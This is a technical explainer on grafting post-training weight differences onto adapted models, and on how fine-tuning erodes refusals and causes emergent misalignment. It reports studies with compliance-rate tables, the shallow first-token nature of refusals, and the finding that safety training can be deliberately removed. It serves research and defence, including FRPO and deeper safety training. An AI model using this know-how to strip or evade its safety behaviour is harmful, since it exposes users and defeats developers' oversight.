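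Cao and colleagues at Meta ran a similar test with a document about a subject that Llama 3.1 had never seen. The official post-trained models got none of 60 questions about it right. After continued pre-training and with the post-training difference added, both the 8B and 70B models scored 76.7%. The paper describes the losses on other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for the 70B model. The 8B model, however, fell from 67.9 to 56.5 on a function-calling test and from 69.5 to 60.4 on a programming test. Its score for following precise instructions rose a little, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed these losses.

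### Moving post-training to a newer base

The difference can also come from an older version of the model. Cao and colleagues added Llama 3's post-training difference to the base version of Llama 3.1. With no further training, the resulting 70B model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 Instruct model's performance on average. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 49.8, almost the same as Llama 3 Instruct's 50.0 but well below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 66.2. The combined model had Llama 3's post-training, and Meta had improved its post-training for Llama 3.1.

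Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) did the same with the 8B models in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They report a 46.9% gain in instruction-following over the untouched Llama 3.1 base, which was enough to surpass the official Instruct version.

Llama 3 and 3.1 are similar, however, and other updates can change a model more. Gu, Fu and colleagues warn in *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* that small adapters trained on one version of a base model often perform much worse on the next. When a provider releases a new version, developers should test the old adapter on it before relying on it, and keep the training data in case they need to retrain.

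### How strongly to apply each difference

Reducing the strength of post-training can improve performance on some tasks. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 18 open-weight models and scaled the weight changes from post-training in steps of one eighth, without further training. They tested the resulting models on 21 tasks, such as classification and picking answers out of a text, with a few worked examples in each prompt. All 18 models did best below full strength, often at a little over half.

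The gains were modest and sometimes came with large losses elsewhere. Llama 3 8B rose from 58.3 to 61.9 at half strength, but its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended questions, fell by almost 16 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.4 points at five eighths strength and lost less than one point of win rate. A company that extracts names from contracts could use such a setting, but it would be a poor choice for an assistant that talks to the public, especially as the study didn't measure refusals.

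Huang and colleagues measured safety on a Chinese version of Llama made by another team. With Meta's post-training difference added at full strength, only 20.9% of the model's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the difference raised that to 99.9%, but unsafe answers to prompts involving insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had already been fine-tuned on Chinese example answers, adding the difference at half strength gave Chinese answers every time and an unsafe rate of 1.5%. A weakened post-training difference may therefore need to be combined with fine-tuning on some example answers.

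Scaling down the domain difference is safer, since the full post-training stays in place. In *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil and gas drilling. They trained LoRA adapters on the raw reports, using either the base or the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then applied all the adapters to the post-trained versions. They scored answers to drilling questions by how close they were in meaning to reference answers.

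Adapters trained on the base models did better at every saved checkpoint. At full strength, though, they were no better than the untouched model for Qwen and worse for Llama. Reducing the strength to 0.3 raised Qwen's score from 68.8 to 71.9, and reducing it to 0.4 raised Llama's from 63.2 to 68.5. These were the best strengths, but Guerra and colleagues picked them on the same questions they report, so the best scores are slightly inflated. A developer can avoid this by choosing the strength on one set of questions and reporting results on another.

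The same study gives a reason not to collect documents when example answers would do. Adapters trained directly on the post-trained models with question-and-answer pairs (about 320, judging from the training schedule) scored 75.7 for Qwen and 75.5 for Llama. These scores were higher than any achieved with the 17,000 raw reports alone. Combining the two kinds of adapter raised Llama's score to 76.0 but did not improve Qwen's.

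### When the data is a small set of example answers

Wu and colleagues observed that fine-tuning post-trained models directly often brings marginal gains or even losses. Their method, Shadow-FT, instead fine-tunes the base model on the example answers and adds the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model without scaling them down.

In *GIFT*, Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the main methods on the same data. For mathematics, they trained on 2,000 worked solutions and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. For medicine, they used 10,000 exam questions.

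| Model and subject | Unchanged | Direct fine-tuning | Shadow-FT | RE-Adapt | GIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 16.8 | 8.9 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 16.5 | 8.4 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 41.3 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B, mathematics | 16.8 | 12.2 | 17.4 | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 62.6 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 63.1 | 68.8 |

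Direct fine-tuning made every model worse at the subject it was supposed to learn. This may be partly because Ruan and colleagues sampled the mathematics answers with a good deal of randomness, which they say exaggerates the damage. RE-Adapt's low scores are unsurprising, because its usual settings remove half of the post-training, and much of these models' skill in mathematics comes from post-training.

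Shadow-FT helped the Llama models slightly but left Qwen2.5 below its starting point at all six sizes tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the original post-training is already strong, a couple of thousand ordinary worked solutions may add little, and it could be best to leave the model alone.

GIFT changes how the base model learns from each token. Before training, the post-trained model reads every example answer and gives the probability $q_t$ it would have assigned to each token. The base model then trains on the weighted loss

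$$\sum_t q_t\,\big(-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

GIFT weights each token by the probability the post-trained model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1. Tokens that the post-trained model found unlikely made up 79.7% of the total loss under ordinary training and 29.6% under GIFT. The adapter therefore learns mostly what is compatible with the post-trained model, to which it will be added. The token weights have to come from the post-trained model, as Qwen2.5 7B scored only 41.0 when they came from the base model.

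This weighting would probably be a poor way to change behaviour. If the pharmacy wants its assistant to state a maximum dose that the post-trained model would have refused to give, that model assigns a low probability to the first words of the answer. GIFT would then give little weight to the tokens that matter most. The published tests cover mathematics, medicine and summarising, where the post-trained model already attempted what the examples show.

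### Side effects of training the post-trained model on documents

Benchmark scores can miss other kinds of damage. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that describe invented facts, companies and products. In one method, they trained the post-trained model directly. In the other, which they call "grafting", they trained an adapter on the base model and added it to the post-trained model. Both methods taught the invented facts, and the researchers then checked what else had changed.

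After direct training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% in the untouched model. None of the training documents mentioned the company. Across a set of made-up names, including a drug called tavoxidine, the average was 59% after direct training and 23% after grafting. A pharmacy that trains its assistant directly on documents about new medicines could therefore make it more likely to accept drugs that don't exist as real.

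In another test, the team taught Qwen3-14B five false claims. Direct training produced stronger belief than grafting, scoring 93 out of 100 against 82. But it also lowered the average score on general abilities from 78.9 to 63.6, while grafting lowered it only to 78.1. Stopping direct training early, when belief had reached about the grafted model's level, recovered fewer than three of the lost points.

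The team used OLMo 3's full set of checkpoints to test how early the training has to happen. They trained adapters on the 32B model after mid-training, SFT and DPO, and at the end of post-training, then tried each on the later checkpoints. Only the adapter trained before post-training left the model's preferences between pairs of options as consistent as before. For this purpose, a developer therefore needs a base model rather than an intermediate post-training checkpoint.

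Grafting can produce a weaker form of the new behaviour than direct training does. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.6 for how clearly it showed the trained behaviour after direct training, and 42.5 after grafting. Grafting also worked less well with conversations than with documents. Direct training of Qwen3-14B on bad medical advice made 15% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to the user's interests. With the grafted adapter, almost none were misaligned at normal strength, but 15.8% were at three times that strength. The effects of harmful training data can therefore carry over through a graft, and a low rate of misaligned answers at one strength doesn't mean the adapter is safe at another.

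Adding the old post-training difference only approximates post-training the adapted model afresh, but it takes less computation and avoids the worst damage from direct training. Nutter and colleagues compared the methods in a smaller experiment. On school mathematics problems, the freshly post-trained model scored 92%, the grafted model 65%, and the directly trained model 3%.

### When the arithmetic fails

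Subtraction requires a base checkpoint, which isn't always available. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 has no released base, so the makers of its medical version had to start from the post-trained model. Nutter and colleagues tested a partial remedy for direct training on documents. They put a marker before each training document and didn't train the model to produce it. This cut belief in made-up names from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour they wanted.

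A changed tokeniser causes a different problem. A model stores a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. If two checkpoints number their tokens differently, row 5,000 may stand for "drill" in one and a comma in the other, and subtracting one row from the other produces noise. Huang and colleagues had this problem with a Mistral model whose makers had enlarged the vocabulary for Chinese. They left the input and output tables out of the sum and added everything else at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.77, against 7.34 for the makers' own chat version. The post-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B has a few extra tokens, so İrsoy and colleagues kept those rows unchanged. The sum isn't possible if the checkpoints differ in the number or size of their layers.

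Updates can also interfere with each other, especially in small models and after long training. The first sign is usually a score that improves as the strength goes down. In the drilling study, the answers at full strength still covered the reference answers but contained more material that didn't match them. Other signs are replies in the wrong language and worse performance on a skill absent from the new data, such as function calls.

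Combining two LoRA adapters can create interference that plain addition would avoid. The library function that Guerra and colleagues used adds the two adapters' thin tables, $B$ and $A$, before multiplying them:

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. A developer can avoid them by multiplying out each adapter first and adding the results.

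A chat template is the fixed text that software wraps around each message, with markers showing where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. Post-trained models have learned to answer inside those markers, but many base models come without a template. Qwen3-14B's base has none, so Nutter and colleagues used the post-trained version's template for training on conversations. If the template used in training differs from the one used when the model is run, the model may keep writing after its answer, write the user's next message or ignore the system prompt. It may also fail to stop if the training examples lack the marker that ends a turn.

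All of this looks like damage from training, but two quick checks can help show whether it is. The developer can run the untouched post-trained model through the same software, and can load the new adapter at strength zero, which should reproduce the untouched model's answers exactly. If either check fails, the fault is in the software or the template, and more training won't fix it.

### Choosing a checkpoint

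1. Score the untouched post-trained model on the task and on the behaviour worth keeping. Any trained version has to beat it on the task without losing that behaviour.
2. Check for a base checkpoint with the same architecture and tokeniser. If there is none, train the post-trained model.
3. With comparisons, start from the post-trained model or an SFT checkpoint.
4. With example answers, try a LoRA adapter on the post-trained model first. If it scores below the untouched model, train on the base and transfer the adapter, with GIFT's weighting if the examples teach a skill and not a change in behaviour.
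5. With raw documents, train an adapter on the base model and load it onto the post-trained one. Try strengths from about 0.3 to 1, and keep the post-training itself at full strength unless there is a good reason to weaken it.
6. Start from the base model and do all of the post-training only with enough example answers and comparisons to cover refusals, tone and everything else users will expect.

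## How fine-tuning erodes preference-trained behaviour

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. The standard demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat on datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which are collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images.

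The team fine-tuned each model for one pass through the data, using the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
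|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

The system prompt was the same before and after training on each dataset, so it can't explain the rise. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, possibly because the original safety data covered them less well. People can also remove a model's refusals deliberately. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), this is as easy and cheap with closed models that customers can fine-tune as with open ones.

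### Results on newer models

The effect persists in later models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 random examples from Dolly. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, measured on a standard set, rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen.

Some models hardly change, though. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Google's Gemma 1.1 on the same three tasks. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to the same 330 instructions.

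| Training task | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Gemma 1.1 7B, before | Gemma 1.1 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising chats | 1.5 | 23.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Writing database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Gemma still refused almost as often as before, even though it learned the tasks. Its mathematics score, for example, rose from 28.5 to 63.3. Llama 2 also kept refusing after fine-tuning on mathematics, so the outcome depends on both the model and the data.

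*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues downloaded 213 sets of added weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 121 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and 92 for Google's Gemma 3 12B. They ran each tuned model and its original on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored the answers on the same five-point scale.

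On average, the tuned models became riskier in many categories. Qwen's larger shifts included disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, two of which overlap with the weak spots of 2023. Both families became safer on copyright. In many categories, the standard deviation across models was larger than the average shift, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any one fine-tune.

The most common outcome was a shift of less than 0.08 points, which the study labels "largely unchanged". This label fitted between 44% and 65% of the test cases (each a model paired with a category), as implied by the scores of a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

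These figures don't give the odds for a typical customer, because the sample isn't representative. It includes a medical model, a pirate impersonator and a Turkish Wikipedia model, but also models that researchers trained to refuse more or to deceive. Seventeen of the Qwen models are checkpoints from just three training runs.

Asking a fine-tuned model how it has changed doesn't work. When researchers asked models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither, fewer than a third of the answers were right, which is worse than guessing. Formatting may explain part of this, because answers without one of the expected phrases counted as wrong. A specially trained add-on raised accuracy to between 52% and 73%, but its score of 51.9% in the hardest test on Gemma was only 0.9 points above what always answering "unchanged" would have scored.

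Most of this evidence concerns refusals, because good public tests exist for them. Other preference-trained behaviour can erode too. Yoshida and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning increased sycophancy or made a model less likely to admit the limits of its knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn in stages, cites a benchmark on which training on successive tasks weakened instruction-following as well as safety.

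### Emergent misalignment

Erosion makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas emergent misalignment makes it behave badly without being asked to. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, after they trained models on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models also behaved badly well outside that field. In another case, a Qwen3-14B model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

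Emergent misalignment and weakened refusals have different causes, so they need different precautions. A pharmacy that fine-tunes a model on data in which staff recommend the wrong doses risks emergent misalignment, but a careful reader can find and remove those examples. Fine-tuning on correct answers about opening hours can still weaken the model's refusals, and reviewing the data won't prevent this because there are no bad examples to remove.

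They also need different tests. Yoshida and colleagues used only harmful requests, so their results can't show how a fine-tuned model responds to harmless ones.

Emergent misalignment is also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could partly predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. What the model had already learned therefore influences where the damage appears. Varying the learning schedule in one of the narrow fine-tunes produced no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

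### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One explanation for erosion is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by making base models, which have had no safety training, start their answers with a refusal. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 instructions, but the rate fell to 2.1% when its answers started with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun.

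The team then compared the safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained models continued it much as the base models would.

Ordinary post-training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't write half a harmful reply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely gets a low reward for continuing a harmful reply, because it rarely starts one.

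This makes refusals easy to disturb. If they depend on a handful of tokens, training that changes those tokens can undo them, even when the examples have nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models while holding the first five tokens close to the original. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}\right)$$

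where $\pi$ is the model in training, both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text, and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly the method holds position $t$. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely. With $\beta_t$ at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is down to 0.02, so learning there has almost stopped. With $\beta_t$ at 0.1, the value after the fifth token, it is still 0.89.

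With this constraint, training Llama 2 to summarise chats raised its rate of harmful answers to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% under ordinary fine-tuning, and its summaries scored almost as well (50.1 against 51.7). For database queries, the rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%. This is the best evidence for the account, because the team intervened on the supposed cause and most of the damage disappeared. The constraint did lower Llama 2's mathematics score, to 37.4 from 41.7 under ordinary fine-tuning.

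But the account doesn't explain why Gemma's refusals weren't about as fragile as Llama 2's, as they should have been if it were right. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens, and Gemma 1.1 opened with "I am unable" on 96.7% of the harmful instructions. The account also explains little about behaviour that runs through a whole answer, such as flattery or false confidence.

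### Small changes to the weights

Another possible reason for fragility is that preference training changes little of the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork, even when it is free to update every weight. Developers had often assumed that large changes in behaviour needed large changes in the weights.

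A small change could be easy to overwrite, and Bach and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They checked whether new training examples pushed the weights that post-training had changed most back towards their base values. Examples with large gradients (those that change the weights most) did so more than average ones, but only in the last layer, and the correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41.

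The subnetwork finding shows where reinforcement learning changes a model, but not how long those changes last. Later training might miss a small subnetwork altogether. The finding also covers only reinforcement learning, and much of a model's behaviour comes from SFT. So it is compatible with both fragile and durable refusals, and it can't predict which dataset will do damage.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a model behaves like a spring. Alignment stretches it away from what it learned in pre-training, and further training lets it return.

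The argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. If a model gives the next token a probability of 1/2, one bit is enough to store that token, and at 1/8 it takes three bits. Better prediction therefore means shorter files. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so when new data arrives, it has to lose some accuracy on the old. An extra bit per token on the pre-training text lengthens the total enormously, while an extra bit per token on the much smaller alignment data barely matters. The best overall compression therefore sacrifices the alignment data. Ji and colleagues derive the approximate rule

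$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \times \Delta \mathrm{KL}_i \approx \text{constant}$$

where $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta\mathrm{KL}_i$ is how much further the model moves from that dataset's distribution. If the pre-training text is 10,000 times the size of the alignment data, a small new dataset should harm the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much.

The proof assumes that a model is trained on the pre-training text, the alignment data and the new data together, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model trains it on the new data alone, after the earlier training. Ji and colleagues identify a different assumption as the main weakness, the one about how probability is distributed within each dataset.

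"Language Models Resist Alignment" ran two kinds of experiment. To test "resistance", it fine-tuned base models and saved a copy after each third of the data. It then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions also use different texts, and an earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict.

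"Rebound" is the idea that a model pushed further from its original behaviour returns to it faster. To test this, models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with the most good training started out best, declined fastest and ended up worst. The decline then levelled off. This pattern fits the idea of rebound, but the second dataset taught the exact opposite of the first. A company's customer service records don't do that, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning on them.

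Ji and colleagues also found that rebound grew stronger with more pre-training and, in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, with model size. If the size effect held generally, today's much larger models would be more fragile. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. They safety-trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. At the same KL divergence from the starting point, the larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness. This result is more relevant to most outside developers because harmless mathematics is closer to what they do.

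Bach and colleagues found movement in the direction that elasticity predicts. They trained Llama 3.1 on the fifth of Dolly with the largest gradients, and separately on a fifth with average gradients. The large-gradient version ended up closer to the base model (a divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from the aligned one (0.14 against 0.06). It also complied with 15.1% of harmful requests, against 4.9% for the average-gradient version.

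The large-gradient examples were mostly classification and short factual questions, where the target was a word or two and the aligned model would have written more. Short answers may be closer to raw text than a chat assistant's replies are, which alone could explain some of the movement towards the base model. Whether or not this explanation is right, fine-tuning on thousands of one-word labels can erode a chat model's preference-trained behaviour more than fine-tuning on the same number of full replies.

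Elasticity explains why the damage so often looks like a return to old behaviour and why a small amount of data can have a large effect, but not why most of the 213 models' category scores barely moved or why copyright scores improved.

### Suppressed or erased

A behaviour that has stopped appearing may still be in the model. Stanford HAI's brief, co-written by Qi and others from the 2023 team, makes this point about harmful answers. Fine-tuning on a few examples made models comply with kinds of request that the examples didn't cover, so it can't have taught the models those answers. It must have exposed something that safety training had only suppressed. Refusals that disappear after fine-tuning could likewise still be in the model.

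The best evidence of erosion concerns knowledge and skills. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues on "spurious forgetting", in which a model seems to lose an ability but still has it and only fails to apply it to the task. The ability can be recovered, and freezing the network's lowest layers during training largely prevents this.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models before and after a stage of training, question by question. They counted the questions that a model first got right and then got wrong, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. On a test with four options, where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, that correction is

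$$\frac{1-0.8}{4-1}\times(1-0.7) = 0.02$$

or two percentage points. Most stages caused only low to moderate forgetting, and larger models usually forgot less. Some of what remained was not really forgetting. When someone asked a model specialised in programming who had been president of the United States, it could reply with the answer buried in a block of code. A few examples in the prompt helped.

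For refusals, the evidence is less direct. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model can continue writing a harmful answer even while its internal state contains a signal that the answer is harmful. The signal is faint at the tokens of the answer itself. But if the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a simple classifier can tell from the internal state at that point whether the answer is harmful, and the signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer.

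If fine-tuning leaves that signal in place, a few well-chosen examples might reconnect it to refusing, which would take far less training than teaching the model from scratch what is dangerous. This seems likely for refusals, and it would explain how damage can be fast but shallow. It is much less certain for tone, tact or resistance to flattery, because nobody has found as clear an internal signal for those.

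### Why damage is easy and repair is hard

Even if the behaviour is still there, outside developers struggle to restore it because a behaviour is harder to repair than to disturb. A developer can disturb it with any change to the weights that affects it, without intending the change or even knowing about it. To repair it, the developer needs a target (what the model should do with each kind of request) and a signal that shows whether an answer has come closer to that target.

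Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous questions and 2% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning then lowers the log-odds of refusal by 4 for every question. The model now refuses only 47% of the dangerous questions. It also refuses almost none of the harmless ones, so ordinary users see an improvement.

A developer who notices the problem can easily train the model to refuse more. But if the correction is 6 units instead of 4, the model refuses 99.7% of the dangerous questions and 13% of the harmless ones, so the pharmacy's model again withholds the dose printed on the packet. Without knowing the original rates, the developer can't tell which correction is right. Choosing one is harder in real training, which shifts each kind of question by a different amount.

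A developer who has kept the original weights is in a better position, because they can use the original model's answers as training targets for anything it did well. When Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra safety training, they used the original model to answer harmless instructions and mixed those answers into the training data to preserve its normal behaviour.

That doesn't help with behaviour the developer wanted to change. The pharmacy can copy the original model's refusals to help with poisoning but not its refusals to discuss paracetamol, so someone has to decide which refusals to keep. A few hundred test questions can then provide a usable signal for refusals. For tone or flattery, the developer needs comparisons between answers, which providers rarely release.

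Reinforcement learning tends to disturb earlier behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does, though researchers dispute how much of the difference is due to learning rates.

### What the original developer can do in advance

A model's original developers can try to make its behaviour durable before release, for example by extending safety training beyond the opening words of an answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer begins harmfully, then switches to a refusal at a random point in the first 100 tokens. They then trained Llama 2 further on these examples, along with ordinary refusals and harmless answers.

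When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama 2 gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards. Its win rate on a general test of helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The new model also lost less of its safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, though its safety could still be deliberately removed.

Preference training can also suppress unsafe text beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

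Sabbaghi and colleagues address fine-tuning itself, and their method applies to any behaviour that a reward can measure. A small change to the model that scores best under ordinary RLHF might lower its reward sharply. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimisation (FRPO), looks for a model whose reward stays high even after the worst change that a later developer might plausibly make:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big[\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

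Here $\pi$ is the model before release, $Q$ is any fine-tuned version of it, and $\rho$ limits how far $Q$ can move from $\pi$, on average over prompts. The method doesn't require knowing what data the later developer will use.

Nobody could search through every possible $Q$, but the worst one has a simple form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, which is the formula for the RLHF optimum with the sign reversed. Bad answers become exponentially more common. Substituting this into the objective replaces the inner minimum, apart from a constant, with

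$$-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda}$$

where the approximation holds for large $\lambda$. The model therefore loses credit for inconsistency. Suppose one model always earns a safety score of 0.9, while another earns 1 on nine answers out of ten and 0 on the tenth. Ordinary RLHF rates them equally. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, FRPO gives the consistent model 0.90 and the other 0.45, because a small shift could make that tenth answer common.

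A developer has to choose $\lambda$, and a suitable value in theory is the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral model in 48 different ways, and most of the resulting models had moved from the original by a KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed, so a developer would be unlikely to deploy such a model. Using that range for $\rho$, and a standard deviation of about 0.07, gives a $\lambda$ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2.

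FRPO is a modified version of GRPO that needs no extra computation. In tests on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, safety training with FRPO and with GRPO produced equally safe models at first. After ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca or school mathematics, the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO models. Mistral scored 56.2 on the mathematics after FRPO and 55.5 after GRPO, so the difference in refusals wasn't due to the FRPO models learning less.

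The clearest figures come from an experiment unrelated to safety. The team trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and FRPO, then fine-tuned them on programming. The GRPO version and the best FRPO version, with $\lambda$ at 2, both started at 73.0% on the mathematics test. After fine-tuning, the GRPO version dropped to 42.3%, while the FRPO version kept 64.5%. Their programming scores were nearly the same, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

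FRPO protects only the behaviour its reward measures. A model trained this way for safety might keep refusing dangerous requests after fine-tuning but become more sycophantic. The guarantee also holds only up to the chosen KL limit, and someone who wants to remove the refusals can fine-tune the model past it. The method could hinder honest developers too. If the original reward favoured needless refusals, FRPO would help to preserve them, and the pharmacy would need more training to remove them.

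The experiments began with instruction-tuned models that were already public. An outside developer with a suitable reward could therefore apply the method to a released model before fine-tuning that model for a particular product.

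## Fine-tuning methods and settings that preserve behaviour

An outside developer can limit the damage from fine-tuning at several points, starting with the choice of method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is off-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it didn't write, while in reinforcement learning, which is on-policy, it learns from its own. Several papers have found that on-policy training preserves earlier abilities much better. A 2026 reply argues that much of the difference disappears when developers choose better settings for SFT.

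### Training on the model's own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (picking the right software function for a request). They made dozens of versions with SFT and GRPO under different settings and tested each on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO improved the new skill with hardly any change in the benchmark scores, whereas with SFT those scores fell as the new skill improved, most sharply in mathematics. GRPO ran without its usual KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

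The team then looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the models before and after training, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. A developer can calculate it without testing the old abilities.

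On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model solves a problem with a short correct proof 30% of the time and a long correct proof 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Rewarding its correct answers removes the wrong ones and leaves the two proofs in their original ratio, at 75% and 25%. SFT on a dataset of long proofs moves the model to 100% long proofs. Both models are now always right, but the first has a divergence from the original of $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, and the second $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. *RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the closest of all the fully correct models. (The proof and this example measure the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which predicted forgetting almost as well.)

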